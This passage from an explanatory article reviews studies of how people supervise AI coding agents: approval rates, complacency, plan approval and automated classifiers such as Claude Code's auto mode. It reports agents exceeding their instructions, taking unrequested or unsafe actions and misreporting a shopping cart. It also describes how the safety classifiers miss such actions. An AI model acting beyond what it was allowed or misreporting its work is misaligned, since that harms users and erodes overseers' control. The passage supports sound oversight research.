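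New users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, with interruptions rising from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

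Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. By contrast, in the recorded sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code rarely asked and users often pushed back, but the pushback they counted included objections to work the agent had already finished.

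People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching an error. In Anthropic's sample, they supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. When Claude stopped on its own, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13%. OpenAI's count of successful tasks that involved a human intervention also can't be read as a count of caught errors.

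Experience may not explain the whole change either. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so new users start with approvals whether or not they prefer them.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It puts more weight on people being able to monitor an agent and intervene when necessary. The company has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells Claude, and constant approvals would make Claude slower to use. Its study measured how people supervise Claude but not how many mistakes they catch, so it is better evidence about friction than about safety. Ting Yan's experiment is some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion, since the people who had to approve every action blocked the most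 unrequested ones.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues for supervising agents while they work. Developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has planned for, so testers can't list every sequence of actions in advance, and thorough testing of long sequences costs too much for most organisations. Supervision during the task doesn't have to mean approving each action beforehand. Anthropic also wants people to be able to intervene during the task, so the disagreement is about whether someone who approves everything automatically is still supervising.

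In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often used agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than people who rarely did. Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experienced agent users may therefore supervise differently without catching more defects.

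### Lessons from older automation

Psychologists studied similar problems in aviation and industrial control long before AI agents existed. They use the term complacency for people's tendency to monitor a system less closely after it has worked well for a long time.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show whether one thing consistently rises or falls with another. With more automation, routine performance improved (0.51), but people did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over (−0.34). People also tended to be less aware of what was happening when more was automated (−0.29).

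The trade-off was strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. That change had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure, but these correlations come from at most six experiments.

An agent working on single sign-on could tell the developer that one provider doesn't verify email addresses and ask what should happen to those users. Or it could choose a rule and ask her to approve it. Either way, it interrupts her once, but these results suggest she would be better prepared for a failure if she made the choice herself.

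Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results from such experiments can be used to predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can work out in advance. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, and the failure they tested was a breakdown that forced people to take over. By contrast, a login feature that trusts unverified addresses keeps working, so nobody has to take over.

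Complacency does appear in experiments with agents. Dissanayake and colleagues sometimes had the agent write code that visibly failed its checks. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and whether the hidden defect came before or after a visible failure made no difference overall. But if the effect is real, one task with correct code was enough to make people less careful again.

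### Approving the plan

Approving a plan takes less attention than approving a hundred actions, and mistakes are easiest to fix before work begins. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The study varied whether people could edit the agent's plan or had to accept it and, independently, whether they approved or corrected each step or let the agent carry out the plan alone. The table shows how often the outcome was correct.

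| | Agent works alone | Person approves or corrects each step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent's plan unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant, though being involved took more mental effort. Three of the six tasks had flawed plans. People who couldn't edit those plans still trusted them 79–97% of the time, depending on the task and group. People who could edit plans were hardly better at telling good ones from bad ones.

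Editing plans and approving steps had large effects on some tasks that the average success rates don't show. In a currency exchange, the agent put two transactions into one step and then carried out only one of them. It always failed with the original plan, while 10–13% of people succeeded when they could edit it. On an alarm-setting task whose plan was already correct, editing lowered success from 89–95% to 75–82%. Approving each step helped most with a trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary. It raised success from 3–6% to 22–23%.

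Across the study, the agent succeeded 1.8% of the time with the worst plans and 66.7% of the time with the best, so catching a bad plan would be very valuable. But a third of the best plans still ended in failure, and approving the plan could not have prevented those failures.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so its success rates are weak evidence about today's agents. People may still trust plausible but flawed plans, since newer models write more convincing ones. The plan format allowed only one action per step, which may explain some of the harm from editing. Feng and colleagues describe a "consultant" role, in which a person comments on the plan and the agent rewrites it. This might avoid formatting mistakes, but He and colleagues didn't test it.

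People also miss errors even when they can check an agent's work at several points. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. The participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, approve actions that couldn't be undone, and read a summary at the end. They ran three tasks at once, as people often do with agents. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one, the agent recorded three items in a shopping cart that held two, and the participant believed the record. In 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass, the person and agent got the answer wrong.

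In a second study by the same researchers, participants judged the agent's finished work. They found the fewest errors when a flowchart summarised the agent's process, and the most when the display compared the task's requirements with the result. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The developer may therefore learn more from a list of the agent's assumptions about login providers than from a summary of the steps it took.

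### Letting a program approve

Some products now use another AI model to decide which actions need human review. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without a check. A separate model, called a classifier, allows or blocks riskier actions, such as most commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

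The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude has to stop and ask the person.

In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged. It leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

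When the classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, may not mean that the agent can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode is safer than turning off all prompts but shouldn't replace careful human review of critical systems.

The code editor Cursor has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. It interrupts the user in only about 7% of conversations, because the agent can often find a safer alternative by itself. These figures show that the system interrupts people less, but we can't tell how well it protects them because Gomes and McPeak don't report how many unsafe actions it allows.

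The 4% figure also helps interpret Claude Code's 93% approval rate. If about 4% of permission requests deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve about 96%. This comparison is rough because the two products don't send the same actions for approval.

Hossain and colleagues tested a program that records what the agent does and tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of cases in which one agent caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. It could do this because the user had stated a rule, such as to send only summary totals.

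None of these systems would reliably prevent the email flaw in single sign-on. The agent would introduce it through ordinary edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. Nobody has told the agent to refuse unverified addresses, so a program has no rule to enforce. Automatic approval systems could still block the agent from deleting live accounts and leave the developer more time to think about who should be able to log in.

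### When another check helps

Whether extra checks catch more errors depends on why reviewers miss them. Suppose the email flaw is visible at four checkpoints, and a reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing it at each. If her misses are independent lapses of attention, she has an 87% chance of catching it by the fourth. But if the 40% of reviewers who know that email addresses can be unverified always notice the flaw and the rest never do, four checks catch it 40% of the time, the same as one.

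Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of participants who fixed the hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A second look by the same person is unlikely to help much with the hardest defects. A second check would help more if it supplied new evidence, such as the result of trying to log in with an unverified address.

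Having people approve an agent's actions beforehand is the checkpoint with the best evidence of catching errors. People stopped 45–76% of the planted unsafe requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and about 60% of the unrequested actions in Ting Yan's. Those errors were requests to do something specific, such as sending a file. People would probably catch fewer flaws hidden in code this way.

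The best evidence on flaws in code comes from checks of finished work, in which Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects. Each task was a single function, so this is also the closest evidence on checking after a subtask. None of these experiments compared checking after each part of a larger project with checking once at the end, using the same planted errors. Plan approval has the weakest support, since people mostly trusted the flawed plans they saw.

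Other common figures show only that someone had a chance to object. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of agents' actions through its public interface, and says its method tends to overestimate this. Neither that figure nor the 93% approval rate shows how many errors people caught. A company could test its approvals by occasionally planting a harmless but clearly unauthorised request and counting how many people refuse it.
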